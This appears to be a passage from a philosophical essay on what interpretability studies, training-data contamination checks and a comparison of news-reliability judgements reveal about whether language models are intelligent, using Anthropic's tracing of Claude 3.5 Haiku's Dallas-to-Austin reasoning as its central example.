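One way to find out how a model reaches an answer is to trace the computation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which is right, but it could have done so in two ways. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The researchers went about it as follows:

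1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computations using "features", patterns of activity that people can more easily interpret. One group of features, for instance, was active when a text concerned Texas.
2. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. "Dallas" activated the Texas features. These combined with features for naming a capital, and together they made "Austin" more likely.
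3. They tested this account by interfering. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the corresponding ones for California, leaving the sentence unchanged. The model now answered "Sacramento". With the features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta".

If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California in the middle of the process should not have produced the capital of California. The model was using an intermediate result, Texas, that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. It had to recall two facts and combine them to reach a third. The researchers also found a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using recall and inference at the same time.

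The model used two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. That description was behavioural evidence about the model's method, and the evidence from inside the model showed that it was wrong.

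Interfering with the model is the important step, because finding information about Texas in a model shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner give a similar example from grammar. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal signals, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

This kind of work has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and combining two recalled facts about Texas is far simpler than producing a research proof. Still, the work is directly relevant to step 3 of the objection, the claim that models lack whatever else intelligence requires. If intelligence also requires the ability to combine what one knows to reach a conclusion, this model had a modest amount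 of that ability. The same method could help a critic, for example by showing that an impressive answer came from a memorised passage. It cannot establish step 2, that intelligence requires more than competence at communication, because tracing a mechanism does not reveal whether that mechanism counts as intelligence. It can only show that a model's grammar and its other skills rely on partly different components, as Hanna and colleagues' circuits did.

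Step 3 also includes the stronger claim that models *could not* have the missing thing. Millière and Buckner mention one kind of evidence that might support this claim, namely mathematical proofs that a given kind of transformer cannot solve certain problems, whatever its training. But such a proof no longer applies if someone changes the model's design or how it is run, for example by letting it write out intermediate steps. A critic would need a proof that covered the whole agent, including its notes and tools, and would then have to show that intelligence requires solving those problems.

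### What the model had already seen

Examiners care whether a candidate saw the questions in advance, even if every answer is perfect, and a model's training history matters for the same reason. The simplest check is to search the training text for long strings of words that also appear in the test, but this catches little besides verbatim copies. Lin notes that a model can also borrow the structure of an argument or paraphrase it closely, and that these failings are more common than near-verbatim copying. Outsiders usually can't run even the simple check, because most leading developers don't publish their training data.

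Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular benchmark. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Kelly and colleagues guard against memorisation by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private.

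Researchers who train a model can also control its training text. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models learned only from text where every verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right form of the verb when many words separated it from its subject. They could not have copied this from examples, because the training text contained no sentences of that kind.

A model's training history can therefore show whether a particular success was recall, which affects how much the success counts against step 3. A defender who ignores this history will overestimate what the model's successes show. But the history supports less than critics sometimes claim. A model can learn from an enormous amount of human text and still produce things that were not in it, and there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to find. A training history also doesn't show what a model could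 learn from different training, so it does not support the claim that no language model could be intelligent. It has no bearing on step 2 either, except perhaps that if training on text produces skills beyond language, competence at communication and the "something more" may be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Edoardo Loru and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) examines whether language models and people reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Walter Quattrociocchi, who joined Capraro and Marcus in replying to Chen and colleagues, also worked on the study. The researchers asked six language models to judge how reliable news sites were, and compared the results with ratings from two organisations that assess news media. They also had models and ordinary people follow the same procedure of selecting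 criteria, retrieving material from a site and justifying a verdict.

The models' ratings largely matched the experts', but the models' criteria differed consistently from people's. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied on associations between words, whereas people considered the context. They also found political asymmetries in the models' ratings and a tendency to mistake a reliable-sounding style for reliability.

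If intelligence depends on how a judgement comes about, this gives some support to step 2, because it shows that a good verdict alone can't settle whether a model is intelligent. It gives less support to step 3, because different criteria aren't always worse. Two doctors may correctly diagnose the same illness from different symptoms. To show that the models lack judgement, a critic has to find cases where their criteria lead them to wrong verdicts. A well-written site full of made-up claims would be a good test. If the models trusted it because of its style, that would be a real defect in them, though later models might not share it.

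The criteria a model selects and the justification it writes are also behaviour, and Claude's account of its own arithmetic shows how unreliable such explanations can be. People's explanations of their own choices are not much better. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, more than chose any other, but they said they chose it for its quality. A stronger test would change one thing at a time, such as the name of the newspaper an article is attributed to, and check whether the model's verdict changed.

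### Whether the other evidence is independent

A defender might say that all of this evidence is behavioural in the end. Lindsey and colleagues called some features "Texas" because they were active when the model read about Texas and because altering them changed what it wrote. Without inputs and outputs to compare them with, the features would have been just long lists of numbers. Neuroscientists likewise know which brain areas handle language only because they scanned people who were reading.

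So evidence about mechanisms depends on behaviour for its interpretation, but it can still reveal something that behaviour does not. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman who had been completely unresponsive since a car accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis while she was in a scanner, her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. The researchers knew what this response meant only because the volunteers could say what they were imagining, but they could then detect a mind in someone who showed no outward sign of one.

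Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they give plenty of outward signs but it is unclear what produces them. Looking inside Block's lookup-table machine would immediately show that it wasn't intelligent, however well it conversed. Looking inside a real model is harder, but it can show whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out, even when the answer is the single word "Austin" in both cases. Chen and colleagues are right that people credit each other with understanding without looking inside each other's heads. But this reflects the evidence people usually have, and is no reason to ignore better evidence when it is available.

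The defender can fall back on a broader claim, that a mechanism matters only because it helps predict what the system would do in other circumstances. For example, a model that works out the capital of Texas should also cope with a city nobody has asked it about, while one that has memorised a phrase should not. Ryle might have agreed, since he thought of intelligence as a disposition. But under this broader claim, the effects of altering a model's insides also count as behaviour, so a critic can accept that behaviour is the only evidence and still ask to see the mechanism and the training data.
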